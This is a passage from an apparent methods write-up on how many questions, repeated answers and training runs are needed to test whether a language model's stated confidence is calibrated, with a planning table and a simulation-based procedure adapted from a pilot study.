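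A test can also have too few questions for repeated runs to make up for it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) asked models 47 trick questions, three times each, with different amounts of reasoning. ECE was 0.044 without reasoning and 0.050 with a medium amount, but the latter had a standard deviation of 0.049 across runs, so the paper does not claim a difference. It does point to a pattern that appeared in all three runs of one model, but those runs used the same 47 questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate tests. With 47 independent answers and a variance of 0.15, a test has 80% power only for signed gaps of about 16 points or more.

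Repeated answers are more useful for measuring a change between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions. Much of the variation in difficulty affects both models and cancels out, so chance variation in individual answers is the larger source of remaining noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference in accuracy typically had to reach 11 percentage points to be significant if researchers treated the two sets of scores as separate. Comparing the models question by question lowered this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowered it to between 2 and 4.

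Wang's results concern accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to a change in signed gap. Extra answers to the same questions can help show that training reduced the gap, while showing that the gap has reached zero mainly requires more questions.

Ignoring these complications can make a planned test much too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. If adding questions could make up the whole difference, a test would need about three to six times as many as the simple formula suggests. But adding questions doesn't reduce any part of the missing error that comes from the choice of prompt or grader.

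### Several training runs

A test of one trained model supports a claim about that model. A claim about a training method also has to allow for the differences between models that the same method produces, because each run starts from different random choices. If the true signed gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of τ, and *R* runs answer the same *n* questions, the standard error of the method's average gap is at most

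$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{\mathrm{var}(c-y)}{n}}$$

Asking more questions does not reduce the first term. If τ is 2 points, a single run can easily be 4 points from the method's average, even with a million questions. Showing that the average gap is within 3 points would take about eight runs and 2,700 questions, compared with 1,430 questions for a single model.

This calculation treats τ as known. If researchers estimate it from the runs, a small number of runs gives an even less precise result. With an estimated τ of 2 points, and ignoring the uncertainty from questions, the 95% interval is about ±5 points with three runs, ±2.5 with five and ±1.4 with ten.

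Variation between runs depends on the model. *MVC-Bench* (2026) tested medical models that match images with text, using three random starts for each. The standard deviation of ECE across runs ranged from 0.25 to 2.49 points. These models produce class probabilities, not written percentages, so the figures are only a rough guide for language models.

The CalibSFT experiments give more direct evidence. Their main results come from single runs, but the researchers repeated two of the five reinforcement learning methods with three random seeds. On subjects outside mathematics, RLCR's average AUROC was 0.691 (standard deviation 0.005) without CalibSFT and 0.718 (standard deviation 0.007) with it. Three runs of each are enough to put the gain between roughly 0.01 and 0.04. On mathematics, the gain was larger and the runs varied less.

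The point at which training stops can also matter. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined how ordinary fine-tuning affects confidence signals based on token probabilities or agreement among answers. Across 216 combinations of model, task and signal, fine-tuning made confidence worse at ranking answers in 112 and better in 104. Only 43 of the losses and 47 of the gains were statistically significant. The ranking score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, could fall by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the training data to the next. Researchers who report only their best checkpoint would therefore overstate what the method usually achieves.

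A good average can also hide unreliable results. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) make this point in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, about medical models developed on different samples of patients. They propose reporting the probability of acceptable performance, such as the chance that a new model has a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. The same measure can be applied to training runs. If a method's signed gap averages zero across runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, it would produce a model within 3 points of calibration only 55% of the time.

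### Planning a test

The table assumes one trained model and one answer per question. The rows for the signed gap and λ use the example with easy and hard questions, and the rows for the slope and AUROC assume normally distributed log-odds.

| Aim | Questions, 80% power | Questions, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a remaining gap at λ = 0.5 | 58 | 78 |
| Detect a remaining gap at λ = 0.7 | 151 | 202 |
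| The same, with hard questions only | 61 | 82 |
| Detect a remaining gap at λ = 0.9 | 1,310 | 1,760 |
| Show that the signed gap is within 3 points | 1,430 | 1,800 |
| Detect confidence with 0.5 of its proper spread | 220 | 290 |
| Detect confidence with 0.7 of its proper spread | 600 | 810 |
| Detect confidence with 0.9 of its proper spread | 5,400 | 7,300 |
| Measure λ to ±0.1, initial gap of 30 points | 640 | n/a |
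| Measure λ to ±0.1, initial gap of 10 points | 5,760 | n/a |
| Measure AUROC to ±0.025 | 1,400 | n/a |

For a real model, a simulation based on a small pilot gives a better answer. The following steps adapt Snell and colleagues' procedure to language models:

1. Ask the model a few hundred questions several times each, before and after training, and record its confidence and whether each answer is right.
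2. Choose the smallest remaining error that would matter, such as λ = 0.9, and the margin within which the model would count as calibrated.
3. Set up two imaginary models that state the same confidences as the real one. In the calibrated version, answers are right as often as stated. In the partly updated version, they are right less often, by the amount chosen in step 2. In both, let the true chance vary between questions with the same stated confidence, as it did in the pilot.
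4. Draw a test of the planned size from each version by picking whole questions at random and simulating the planned number of answers to each. For a claim about a method, also simulate several runs with slightly different gaps.
5. Run the planned analysis on both simulated tests, including the confidence intervals and the equivalence test.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 1,000 times, which gives the power to within about 2.5 points. Count how often the analysis detects the remaining error in the partly updated version, how often it wrongly reports one in the calibrated version, and how often it declares each version equivalent.
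7. Change the number of questions, answers or runs until the power is high enough and false alarms stay near 5%.
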